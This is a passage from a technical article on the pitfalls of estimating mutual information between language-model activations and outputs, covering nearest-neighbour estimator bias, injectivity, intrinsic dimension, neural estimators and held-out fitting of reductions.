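- **u grows without limit.** Many samples fit within the width of the noise, and nx and ny grow in proportion to √u. The fixed bias of the middle case tends to zero as u increases, although this does not prove that KSG is consistent along every such path.

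Gorle and Weissman call a neighbourhood saturated when its counts are k − 1 and k. Counting saturated neighbourhoods can fail to diagnose the bias, as their simulations with 8,000 samples, k = 5 and u = 10 show. The true mutual information is 9.64 bits in every row, 0.86 bit below the ceiling.

| Coordinates in each variable | Average estimate (bits) | Average error (bits) | Saturated neighbourhoods |
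|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.24 | −0.41 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 8.60 | −1.05 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 7.25 | −2.40 | 0.03% |

In four dimensions, KSG underestimates the mutual information by a quarter, even though only about two neighbourhoods in 8,000 are saturated. A few extra points in each marginal count end saturation, but the density estimates are still inaccurate.

Estimates can also agree closely across datasets and be far too low. At u = 1 in four dimensions, the standard deviation of the estimates across 30 simulated datasets fell from 0.080 bit with 250 samples to 0.012 bit with 8,000, but the average estimate with 8,000 samples was still 4.38 bits too low.

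Comparing samples of different sizes is more informative. For a fixed distribution, using a tenth of the data divides u by ten. In the four-dimensional example, reducing u from 10 to 1 changes the error from −2.40 to roughly −4.4 bits, so the estimate would drop by about 2 bits, which is enough for Holmes and Nemenman's subsampling check to detect. An estimate that rises by nearly one bit each time the data doubles is probably limited by the ceiling.

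Removing the bias by collecting more data can take millions of samples. With four dimensions and k = 5, the predicted bias is still −0.11 bit at u = 10,000, which corresponds to 8 million samples when the true mutual information is 9.64 bits. At u = 1,000,000 the calculated bias is positive, at 0.04 bit, so an uncorrected KSG estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, even in this Gaussian family.

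Researchers can also use the theory to correct the bias. The fraction of saturated neighbourhoods falls steadily as u rises, so they can infer u from that fraction and subtract the corresponding bias. At u ≈ 0.75 with 8,000 samples, this reduced the typical error from 3.00 to 0.04 bit in one dimension and from 3.45 to 0.07 bit in two. In four dimensions it reduced the error only from 4.67 to 0.85 bit. Using the true u there gave an error of 0.014 bit, so the remaining difficulty is inferring u from saturated neighbourhoods, which are rare.

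Gorle and Weissman's proof that the correction works covers only their Gaussian model, with u inside an interval chosen in advance. If a researcher knows that the data come from that model, estimating the variance of X − Y directly is more accurate. Activations paired with a logit differ from that Gaussian model in almost every respect, including the number of coordinates in each variable, and the proof does not justify applying the correction to them.

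### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

Other estimators can exceed KSG's ceiling, as the local non-uniformity correction does. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a method can do so reliably only by assuming something about the distribution. They consider any method that turns N samples into a number B, with the guarantee that B is no greater than the true mutual information in at least 99% of samples, whatever the distribution. For any such method and at least 50 samples, there is at least a 96% chance that

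B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats.

With 8,000 samples the right-hand side is 23 nats, or 33 bits, however large the true information is.

The proof relies on the difficulty of counting rare values. Suppose 8,000 samples of a variable include no repeats. The variable might have a few billion possible values or infinitely many, because either would almost certainly produce a sample without repeats. With a few billion values, neither the entropy nor the mutual information can exceed about 32 bits. A method guaranteed to overestimate only rarely must therefore allow for the smaller number. The result carries over to continuous variables because dividing their values into categories can approximate their mutual information as closely as desired.

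KSG does not come with this guarantee, so the theorem does not explain its ceiling. But the theorem does mean that a reliable claim of 100 bits between an activation and an embedding requires an assumption, such as local straightness, as well as data. McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that gives up the guarantee, and argue that it can still be useful when the information is large.

### Categories carry the same information at every layer

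These limits hardly matter for behaviour labels, whose entropy is far below any ceiling of order log N. Determinism causes a different problem for these labels, because it makes the true mutual information the same at every layer.

Under greedy decoding, the model always chooses the token with the highest probability, so the prompt determines the whole answer and, with a consistent labelling procedure, its label. If no two prompts produce the same activation at some layer, that activation determines the prompt, and therefore the label. Nothing remains uncertain once the activation is known, so H(Y|X) is zero and

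I(X;Y) = H(Y).

This holds at the second layer just as it does at the thirtieth, provided that distinct prompts give distinct activations at both.

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove a related result for classifiers without assuming distinct activations. If a network classifies every input correctly, its last hidden layer determines the correct class. Each layer is computed from the one before, so by the data processing inequality the earlier layers cannot contain less information about the class. Every layer therefore contains exactly H(Y) of information about it.

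If the activation almost determines the output, layers can differ only slightly in their information about the output. Suppose there are two labels and a prediction from the last layer is wrong 1% of the time. By Fano's inequality, which limits the remaining uncertainty in terms of the error rate, H(Y|X) is at most 0.081 bit. Every layer's information is therefore between H(Y) − 0.081 bit and H(Y), so no two layers can differ by more than 0.081 bit.

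Sampling at a higher temperature lowers the true mutual information equally at every layer whose activation identifies the prompt, so it does not restore the differences between those layers. The same prompt can now produce different labels, so the prompt carries less information about the label, and an activation that identifies the prompt carries exactly as much information about the label as the prompt does.

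An estimate can still change greatly from layer to layer. Suppose the model complied with four prompts and refused four others. At an early layer, one coordinate takes the values 1, 2, 3.1, 4.3, 5.6, 7, 8.5 and 10.1, and compliances and refusals alternate along it. At a later layer, the four compliances are close together and far from the four refusals. At both layers, the coordinate determines whether the model complied, so the true information is 1 bit. Ross's estimator with k = 1 gives −0.89 bit for the early layer and 1.10 bits for the later one. The estimates differ only because different prompts are near each other at the two layers.

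With enough prompts, the estimator could resolve an alternating pattern of fixed width, but in a real network the labels may be mixed at distances much smaller than the gaps between any prompts a researcher could collect. If so, a rising curve across layers shows that prompts with the same label are moving closer together relative to the others. This is worth knowing because the information that a small probe can use depends on it, and later computation may too, but it is not a gain in mutual information.

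### Do distinct prompts give distinct activations?

The argument about layers depends on injectivity, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. A language model can be injective on prompts even though many of its components merge different vectors. Layer normalisation, for example, discards a vector's mean and scale. But a prompt is a sequence of tokens, so the network receives only a finite set of the vectors that its components could process. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes language models as invertible when the inputs are real tokens, but not for arbitrary vectors.

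*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves injectivity for the last-token activation of standard decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, randomly chosen initial weights give them all different activations with probability one. The paper also shows that gradient descent does not move the weights to a point where two prompts share an activation in any finite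 number of steps.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. Someone could still build a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

The experiments are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without errors, from GPT-2 Small's activations at every position in a layer. This does not show that one can recover a prompt efficiently from the last position alone.

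von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to each layer separately and tests it independently. He drew prompts from 100,000 texts and ran Llama 3 and Qwen models on them in 16-bit arithmetic, and found no exact collisions. Rounding the activations to 8 bits produced none either. Rounding them to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in deeper layers. He notes that the theorem describes an idealised network with continuous weights, and that 100,000 texts are a tiny part of all possible prompts.

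Very long prompts are a more serious exception. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that the final activations of some pairs of distinct sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences get longer. Eventually the difference is too small for the computer's arithmetic to represent, and the model cannot distinguish the prompts.

For ordinary prompts of moderate length, we can therefore reasonably treat the last-token activation as determining the prompt at every layer after attention has brought in the earlier tokens. An activation at an earlier position identifies at most the text up to that point, and the token embedding identifies only one token, so the true information can differ between positions, or between the embedding and later layers. Above the first few layers, however, injectivity implies that the improvement *How Much is Left?*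 found in its probes comes from how the network arranges the information.

### The dispute over compression

Researchers argued over the same problem in much smaller networks. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* reported that training has two phases. The network first learns to fit its labels, and then its layers lose information about the input. Proponents called the second phase compression and argued that it helps networks perform well on new data.

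*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) recounts that Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018 and attributed the fall to the activation functions. The original network used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow, more neurons approach these limits, and their values collect in the outermost bins. Networks with ReLU neurons, which level off on only one side, showed no such fall in their ReLU layers. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) reports that the response to the critique said Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly".

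*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that both sides had relied mainly on binning. Binning discards fine differences between activations, so it hides the fact that the true mutual information is infinite or constant in such networks.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld and colleagues show that the binned estimates had measured clustering, falling when activations gathered together and rising when they spread out. In a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, dividing each neuron's range into just two intervals still gave almost every one of 10,000 images its own cell in all layers throughout training, so the estimate hardly changed. Clustering does not require neurons whose outputs level off, since a purely linear network showed it too. A regularised tanh network showed no compression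 but generalised better than the original, which is evidence against the claim that compression improves generalisation.

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists later studies that observed compression in ReLU networks, and others in which compression depended on the initial weights or the size of the bins. These results are easier to interpret as clustering at a particular resolution than as changes in mutual information.

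### Adding noise

Adding noise to the activations hides small differences between them, which makes the mutual information finite and lets it differ between layers. Goldfeld and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during training and use, so the noise is part of the network being studied. A layer's information about the input is then roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be told apart despite the noise.

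In one digit classifier, noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1 hardly affected accuracy. The network made 50 errors without noise, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5.

The researcher chooses the amount of noise, and that choice can change whether the mutual information rises or falls during training. In an example with a single neuron and four inputs, three of the inputs belong to one class, and their activations gradually merge during training. For the same training, the mutual information falls as they merge if there is little noise. With more noise, those three inputs are indistinguishable from the start, so the mutual information only rises as the two classes separate.

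Estimation also still requires many samples. The guaranteed error of their estimator shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, but with a constant factor that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For a network with at most ten neurons in each hidden layer, the theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nat. They used 4 million after checking that adding more did not change the estimate.

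The scale of a language model's activations also creates a difficulty, because multiplying an activation by ten while keeping the noise fixed changes the mutual information. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between any two prompts in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the last. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate would make the closest pair at the first layer almost indistinguishable but leave the closest pairs at the other two layers easy to separate. Mutual information measured with that noise could therefore rise with depth just because the activations get larger. Von Strauss found that distances between prompts were roughly stable across layers once he divided them by a typical activation size for each layer, so noise proportional to that size would be a fairer choice.

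It may be impossible to add enough noise to reveal differences between layers while leaving the model working normally. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested whether any of 1,536 forms of Gaussian noise on single-layer activations could protect the privacy of prompts. None kept the model's predictions moderately accurate and gave moderate protection against an attacker who accounts for the noise's shape. As long as the noisy activation still identifies the prompt, it carries as much information about the label as the prompt does, at every layer. Noise strong enough to change that is likely to damage the predictions too. A researcher can avoid the damage by adding noise only to recorded copies of the activations, but the estimate then depends on a noise level that has no counterpart in the model.

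## Where high-dimensional activations break the estimator

KSG can also fail when the activation leaves the output uncertain and the true mutual information is modest. The method needs prompts with nearby activations to be alike in whatever matters for the output. When activations have thousands of coordinates, such prompts often aren't alike in this way, and the estimate is then usually too low.

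*Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) tested estimators on 40 tasks with known mutual information and between 1 and 50 coordinates in each variable. The tasks were built from Gaussian and Student distributions, for which a formula gives the exact value, by bending or stretching the variables in ways that leave it unchanged. With 10,000 samples, KSG was accurate on most of the low-dimensional tasks. It also needed less data than the alternatives and no tuning, and the paper calls it a solid baseline for low and medium dimensions. But on a Gaussian task in which only two coordinates of X were related to Y, its estimate fell from about 70% of the true 1.02 nats with five coordinates in each variable to about 10% with 25.

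### Irrelevant coordinates

Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts, and the mean of one activation coordinate differs by 4 standard deviations between refusals and compliances. That coordinate carries about 0.91 bit of information about refusal, and a prompt's nearest neighbour along it has the same label about 97% of the time. Adding 4,095 coordinates of independent noise with unit variance leaves the true mutual information unchanged.

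The nearest neighbours, however, are almost entirely different. Each coordinate contributes 2 on average to the squared distance between two prompts, for a total of about 8,192. A difference in label adds only 16. The squared distances from one prompt to the others have a standard deviation of about 160, so the label shifts them by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 prompts, only 58% of nearest neighbours share the prompt's label, compared with 50% by chance. This rises only to 60% with 10,000 prompts and 62% with a million. Measuring activation distances with the maximum norm also gives about 60%. Ross's estimator with k = 3 would return roughly 0.2 bit from the 1,000 prompts.

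A simple classifier built from the same 1,000 prompts would do much better. It would average the activations of the refusals and of the compliances separately, then assign each new prompt to the closer average, and it would be right about 92% of the time. This works better because averaging 500 activations removes most of the noise from every coordinate, while the distance between two individual activations includes all of it.

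A nearest-neighbour estimate close to zero is suspicious if a probe predicts the output well on new prompts. An estimate that rises when the researcher drops coordinates is also suspicious, because dropping coordinates cannot add information.

The noise coordinates also explain the benchmark result. Each side has 25 coordinates, of which only two are informative, so the other 23 supply 92% of the average squared distance. KSG did far better on a task in which every pair of coordinates had a correlation of 0.5. In that task, a single common factor accounts for half the variance of every coordinate, so two activations can't be close unless they are similar in that factor.

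Czyż and colleagues also moved gradually from one structure to the other, with ten coordinates on each side and the true mutual information fixed at 1 nat. Neural estimators, which train a network to recognise matching pairs, lost accuracy when the information was divided among ten separate pairs of coordinates. They recovered some of it as the information was concentrated in fewer pairs, whereas KSG kept getting worse.

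### Nearly equal distances and hubs

In the noise example, the nearest of 1,000 prompts is about 88 away and the farthest about 93. The second-nearest is typically 0.3% farther than the nearest, so small errors in the activations can change which prompt is nearest. This is an example of concentration of distances, in which the gap between the nearest and farthest points shrinks relative to the distances themselves as the number of dimensions grows.

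Concentration also tends to create hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of very many others. The squared distance between two prompts includes the squared length of each activation, measured from the average of the data. A prompt with an unusually short activation is therefore closer to every other prompt. In the noise example, squared lengths have a standard deviation of about 90. A prompt whose squared length is two standard deviations below average is about 180 closer in squared distance to every other prompt, which is 11 times the effect of sharing a label.

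Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, looked for hubs in five language models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections and compared the last-layer activations at the final token by Euclidean distance. For each passage, they counted how many others had it among their ten nearest neighbours. The counts average exactly ten, so if a few are very large, many others must be small. The skewness of the counts measures this unevenness.

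The neighbour counts were highly skewed, and the hubs appeared in the neighbourhoods of passages with unrelated meanings. The distances were less tightly concentrated than in Gaussian data, but there was still a gap between zero and the smallest distance. For one model and text collection, every distance exceeded 15 and only two were below 20. When Nielsen and colleagues compared the vectors that three of the models use to score vocabulary items, the distances went down to zero, but nearly every comparison still had hubs. Counting neighbours directly is therefore safer than inferring the absence of hubs from a plot of distances.

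Hubs give a few outputs too much influence. If one refused prompt is a near neighbour of 100 others in a sample of 1,000, changing its label can alter 100 terms of the average. This makes the estimate less stable than you would expect from the sample size.

### Activations near a lower-dimensional surface

Real activations are easier to handle than 4,096 independent coordinates because their coordinates vary together. The activations may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. The number of dimensions of the surface near the activations is called their intrinsic dimension.

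If the activations lie exactly on such a surface, all of the probability is in a region with zero volume. The activations then have no density in the surrounding space, and the convergence theorem for KSG does not apply. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that finite token sequences can produce only a countable set of activations, which has dimension zero. Strictly speaking, then, a language model's activations never have a density, and treating them as a smooth surface is an approximation that may hold at some distances and not at others.

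KSG can still work when activations lie on a low-dimensional surface, because its formula uses only counts, not the number of coordinates. If a 4,096-coordinate activation is a rotated copy of a three-dimensional variable, the Euclidean distances, and therefore the estimate, are the same as in three dimensions. On a curved surface, this holds approximately if the neighbourhoods are small enough to be nearly flat. The true mutual information is also unchanged, because Czyż and colleagues prove that any continuous one-to-one map preserves it, even if the result has no density.

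#### Measurements in language models

TwoNN, a common method for estimating intrinsic dimension, compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a small radius r grows as rᵈ, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two distances averages 1/d. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first.

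*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak intrinsic dimension estimates of about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 coordinates, or 1 to 3% of the number of coordinates. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds estimates of about 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 coordinates. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used TwoNN on six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and again found an estimated dimension orders of magnitude below the number of coordinates. The estimate peaked in the middle layers for ordinary text. It was mostly higher for longer inputs, and was highest for 100-word passages and much lower for sentences of 8 to 13 words.

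These dimension estimates may be too low. Schulte and Rügamer show that as the true dimension rises, the usual estimators underestimate it by more. On 10,000 prompts from the noise example, TwoNN would give about 400 dimensions instead of 4,096. An estimate of 20 therefore rules out anything like 4,096 independent coordinates, but the true number may be higher than 20.

Changes between layers are also hard to interpret. Schulte and Rügamer prove that Lipschitz layers, which stretch distances by no more than a fixed factor, cannot increase the dimension. Most network layers are Lipschitz, yet the published estimates rise in the early layers. Using 10,000 prompts and three language models, Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise to activations moving apart. The distances to near and more remote neighbours grew by similar amounts, so the ratios between them shrank towards one. They suggest that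 the estimates actually track how widely the variance is spread across directions.

KSG relies on the same distances, so it is less accurate wherever near and distant neighbours are almost equally far away, whatever the true dimension. It therefore probably underestimates mutual information most in the middle layers, where the estimated dimension peaks. A dip in its estimates there could come from the geometry alone.

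The choice of prompts also affects the estimated dimension. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, built 11 datasets of 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, each passage cut off at a noun. The number of different nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000. When a neighbourhood contained fewer points than there were passages per noun, the estimate mainly described how one noun's activations vary with context. Larger neighbourhoods included other nouns, so the estimate described how different words are arranged. This change occurred at the predicted neighbourhood size in all eight models they tested. Nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in ordinary text, but a lower one when both groups had 25 words and 400 passages per word.

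#### When a low intrinsic dimension helps

Twenty dimensions is still many for a nearest-neighbour method, even though it is far fewer than 4,096. If 10,000 samples are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube, a neighbourhood that holds three of them is two-thirds as wide as the cube. With one logit as the output, halving the bias bound of Gao and colleagues would take about two million times as much data. In five dimensions, the low end of the published estimates, the neighbourhood is a fifth as wide as the cube and halving the bound takes 64 times as much data.

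KSG is therefore likely to work on high-dimensional activations only if the activation and output together have an intrinsic dimension of at most about ten. The neighbourhoods must also be small enough that the surface is nearly flat within each one, but large compared with any noise around it. The output must vary among prompts with nearly the same activation, or the problems of near-determinism return. Short prompts built from one template might meet these conditions, but a varied collection of long prompts probably won't.

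### A test with ten latent dimensions

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested KSG on data built to lie on low-dimensional surfaces. They generated ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables with a total of 4 bits of mutual information. They then used one random neural network to map the ten X variables to 500 coordinates and another to map the ten Y variables to 500 coordinates. The networks had fixed weights and added no noise, so each 500-coordinate vector depended on only ten numbers, all of them informative. In these respects the data were easier for KSG than real activations would be.

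KSG returned between 1 and 2.8 bits, depending on k and the number of samples. The tests used 256 and 16,384 samples, and also split each dataset into smaller parts, following Holmes and Nemenman. The estimates didn't approach 4 bits as the parts grew, and extrapolating to an infinite sample was unreliable. With ten dimensions on each side, the total of 20 is about twice the number at which Abdelaleem and colleagues expect nearest-neighbour methods to break down. The drift with sample size is a sign that the estimates are wrong, but it doesn't give the correct value.

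They tested several newer methods on the same data. Their own procedure uses InfoNCE, which trains a network to score true pairs higher than mismatched ones. The procedure stops training when performance on held-out data peaks, but reports the estimate from the training data at that point. It then extrapolates the estimate from subsets of different sizes to an infinite sample.

| Method | Estimate from 256 samples (bits) | Estimate from 16,384 samples (bits) |
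|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with their procedure | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
| GAN-DIME, which learns a density ratio | 1.14 ± 0.15 | 3.51 ± 0.06 |
| LMI, which compresses X and Y separately first | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Nearest neighbours with distances measured along the surface | not reported | 1.72 to 1.86 |
| MINDE, which trains diffusion models | failed | 131 and 412 (two variants) |

Neural estimators are evidently not always accurate, since MINDE's estimates were between 30 and 100 times too high. Measuring distances along the surface didn't fix the nearest-neighbour approach, and it took more than two days of computing and over 128 GB of memory.

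InfoNCE's success depended on having few latent variables. When the same 4 bits were divided among 100 latent pairs, it recovered only part of the information, even from about 100,000 samples. With 500 pairs, its estimates were still far too low. For a simpler linear model, Abdelaleem and colleagues derive the smallest sample in which any dependence is detectable. Their formula gives about 550 samples for 100 pairs and about 18,000 for 500, and measuring the dependence accurately takes more.

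Abdelaleem and colleagues illustrated their stopping rule on this same kind of artificial data, so their results on other data are more persuasive. They estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, close to the true 3.3, from 16,384 pairs of noisy 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, where the images in each pair shared only the digit. The procedure generally matched or improved on plain InfoNCE on the 40 tasks from Czyż and colleagues. For two 50-dimensional Gaussian variables, it gave 1.60 ± 0.03 nats, and the true value was 1.62.

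However, the procedure's error bars can be misleading. On one task that twists Gaussian data into a spiral, with three coordinates per variable, it returned 0.69 ± 0.04 nat when the true value was 1.02. Its numerical check for unreliable extrapolation did not flag this result. A wider network gave 0.99 ± 0.05 nat.

Neural estimators also have limits that better training can't remove. InfoNCE cannot return more than the logarithm of the number of pairs it compares at once, which is 7 bits (about 4.9 nats) for a batch of 128. In one test, *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023) gave the estimators the exact function that a network would otherwise have to learn. The data had 25 strongly related pairs of Gaussian coordinates and about 12.8 nats of mutual information. InfoNCE's estimate was still too low, and another common neural estimator's was far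 too high when batches were small.

### Large coordinates and the choice of scale

If a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, they determine which prompts are neighbours. The harm depends on how many there are. In the earlier example, the average of a single coordinate differs by 4 between refusals and compliances. If we add one irrelevant coordinate with a standard deviation of 100, most nearest neighbours among 1,000 prompts still share a label, because many pairs happen to be close in the large coordinate and the label then influences which of them are closest. With three such coordinates, even the nearest prompts are typically about 15 to 20 apart. A label difference of 4 then has almost no effect on the distance, so nearest neighbours share a label only slightly more often than chance.

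*Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines scGPT, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. One direction held 53.7% of the variance among the vectors that represent genes at the input and 93.4% at the last layer. That direction mainly separates secreted proteins from those that stay inside the cell. Interactions between proteins show up along the next three directions and hardly at all along the dominant one. Distances between these vectors would therefore mostly reflect whether proteins are secreted, even if the researcher wanted to study interactions.

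TwoNN still gave an intrinsic dimension of about 18 at the last layer, compared with 33 at the input. The nearest neighbours probably agree closely along the dominant direction and differ mainly in the others. A researcher can calculate what share of the average squared distance comes from each coordinate, or from each principal direction in case the imbalance is spread over several coordinates. scGPT isn't a language model, but the calculation is just as easy for one.

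Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance removes the imbalance between coordinates, but it also gives irrelevant coordinates the same weight as relevant ones. Czyż and colleagues standardised each coordinate in their benchmark and found that no other preprocessing was consistently better.

#### Scaling an activation against a logit

Standardising leaves another problem when a high-dimensional activation is paired with a single logit. In the noise example, two activations are about 90 apart, while two standardised logits are about 1 apart. The activations alone therefore determine which prompts are neighbours, and KSG returns zero however strongly the logit depends on the activation. It also returned zero for the five pairs when one variable's units were too large.

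There may be no scale that works. Dividing the activation by 64 brings typical distances to about 1.4, close to the typical distance between logits. But the distances are so concentrated that even the nearest activation is about 1.37 away, and roughly two-thirds of pairs of logits are closer than that. This keeps ny large, so the estimate cannot exceed about half a nat however strong the dependence is. Inspecting nx and ny reveals the problem, because if either is usually a large share of the sample, a low estimate is weak evidence of a weak relationship.

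#### Bending and stretching

Changes of coordinates that do more than rescale can also change the estimate. In one experiment, Czyż and colleagues paired a two-dimensional Gaussian X with a Y that had a correlation of 0.8 with X's first coordinate, which gives a mutual information of 0.51 nat. They rotated each X around the origin by an angle proportional to its squared distance from the origin. Each X can still be recovered exactly, so the true mutual information doesn't change. But points at slightly different distances from the origin rotate by different amounts, so X values that were far apart can end up close together. The estimators generally became less accurate as the rotation grew stronger, even with 10,000 samples and only three coordinates in total.

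Long tails had a similar effect. KSG was almost perfect on Gaussian data but got worse as the researchers raised the coordinates to higher powers, which pushes extreme values farther out. It also underestimated the mutual information of heavy-tailed Student distributions. Shortening the tails helped but didn't make KSG as accurate as it was on Gaussian data, and Czyż and colleagues call the reason an open question. Since no one knows the natural coordinates for an activation, repeating the estimate under several reasonable transformations is a useful check. If the results differ greatly, the estimate depends on the choice of coordinates.

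### Prompts and tokens that are not independent

A nearest-neighbour estimate can also be too high because many samples come from the same answer. Activations at adjacent tokens in an answer share nearly all of their context, so they are often close together, and they share any label that describes the whole answer. The estimator then counts these repeated measurements as independent samples.

For example, suppose a researcher takes 30 token positions from each of 50 answers and assigns the answers at random to two equal groups. If every activation's k nearest neighbours come from its own answer, they all share its label, and Ross's estimate is ψ(1,500) − ψ(750), which is 1 bit, the largest possible value for two equally common labels. The activations reveal the label within this sample because they identify which of the 50 answers they came from, but they carry no information about the random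 label of a new answer.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an estimate of intrinsic dimension that pools activations in this way, using up to 30 generated tokens from each of 50 mathematics questions, with k = 20. Each activation has up to 29 others from its own answer, so all 20 of its nearest neighbours could come from that answer. The estimate may then reflect how activations change during an answer more than how they differ between questions. A researcher can detect this problem by calculating the share of neighbours that come from the same prompt, and can avoid it by using one activation per prompt.

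Token position also creates dependence between activations and outputs. Activations may change steadily over the course of an answer, and so may an output such as the number of tokens left to write. Each then carries information about the other because both change with position. This dependence is real in data pooled across positions, but it may be absent among tokens at the same position.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that a shared drift can make a permutation test report influence where there is none. They measured transfer entropy, the information that one series' past gives about another's next value beyond what the second series' own past gives. The series were the actions of agents trained in separate runs, which could not have influenced each other, but all the agents explored less as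 training went on. Ordinary permutation tests reported an influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in another. Shuffling only within blocks of training time reduced these rates to about 5%, the intended false-positive rate, but worked less well in a version with four learning agents. They estimated transfer entropy by counting categories rather than with KSG, but the error came from the shuffling, which destroys the drift along with any real dependence. Shuffling activations across token positions would also destroy both.

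Taking one activation from each prompt doesn't guarantee useful neighbours either. Near-copies of a prompt, such as the same request with different names, form tight groups much as exact duplicates do, and so do prompts that end in the same word. In the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, Osman and colleagues found that almost all of an activation's nearest neighbours came from passages ending in the same noun whenever enough such passages were available. In the last layers, the share fell to between 20% and 40% for the most varied datasets, still far above chance.

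This can be misleading if harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. If most of the harmful prompts end in a question mark and most of the harmless ones in a full stop, an estimate for refusal may largely measure punctuation. Chat software usually adds the same formatting tokens after every request. Using activations from the last of these tokens partly solves the problem, because the current token is then identical for all prompts and can't determine which activations are neighbours. The earlier wording can still affect this, and prompts written from one template may remain close together for reasons unrelated to refusal.

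## Reducing the activation's dimension, and other estimators

Nearest-neighbour methods work in up to about ten dimensions, but an activation has thousands. A researcher can reduce the activation's dimension before estimating or use an estimator that doesn't rely on distances. The most dependable approach for behaviour labels does both, using a probe to summarise the activation.

### What a reduction preserves

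Suppose we replace the activation X with T = f(X), where f is a rule chosen in advance, such as keeping three particular coordinates. By the data processing inequality, the true I(T;Y) is a lower bound on I(X;Y). Reducing the output too can lower this bound further but cannot raise it.

The inequality applies to the true mutual information, not to estimates of it. In the earlier example of one informative coordinate among 4,095 noisy ones, Ross's estimator returns roughly 0.2 bit for the whole activation but close to the true 0.91 bit for the informative coordinate alone. Dropping the noisy coordinates adds no information, but it raises the estimate by reducing its error.

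The estimate after a reduction can also be too high, because of random scatter or duplicate prompts. If the reduced activation carries 0.10 bit and the estimator returns 0.15, that estimate may exceed what the whole activation carries. A researcher can claim a lower bound on the whole activation's information only after allowing for the estimator's error.

### Fitting the reduction on separate prompts

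Many reductions depend on the data, and those that use the labels can make activations appear to carry information about the labels when they don't. For example, suppose 1,000 activations are pure noise in 4,096 coordinates, with 500 chosen at random to be labelled "refused" and the rest "complied". Reducing each activation to its position along the line joining the two groups' averages will separate the groups, even though the labels are random.

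The true mutual information is zero. But averaging 500 activations leaves a little noise in each of the 4,096 coordinates, which adds up to a distance of about 4 standard deviations between the two averages. The two groups' scores on these prompts therefore differ by about the same amount, and an accurate estimator returns about 0.92 bit out of a possible 1. More flexible reductions are worse, because with more coordinates than prompts, some direction will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, however the prompts are labelled.

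The remedy is to fit the reduction on some of the prompts and estimate the mutual information on the others. The reduction then doesn't depend on the second group, so the inequality holds, and random labels give an estimate near zero.

Splitting the prompts leaves less data for each step. When one coordinate carries 0.91 bit, fitting the averages on 500 prompts gives a score that carries about 0.58 bit on new prompts. Fitting on 800 raises this to about 0.68 bit. A common compromise divides the prompts into five parts, fits on four, estimates on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for estimation. It is better to estimate within each part and then average than to pool the scores, because the five fits can put their scores on different scales.

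The two groups of prompts must also be independent. If variants of one question appear in both groups, the reduction can benefit from wording it was already fitted to. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of written reasoning in language models, avoids this by keeping everything derived from the same base question in one group.

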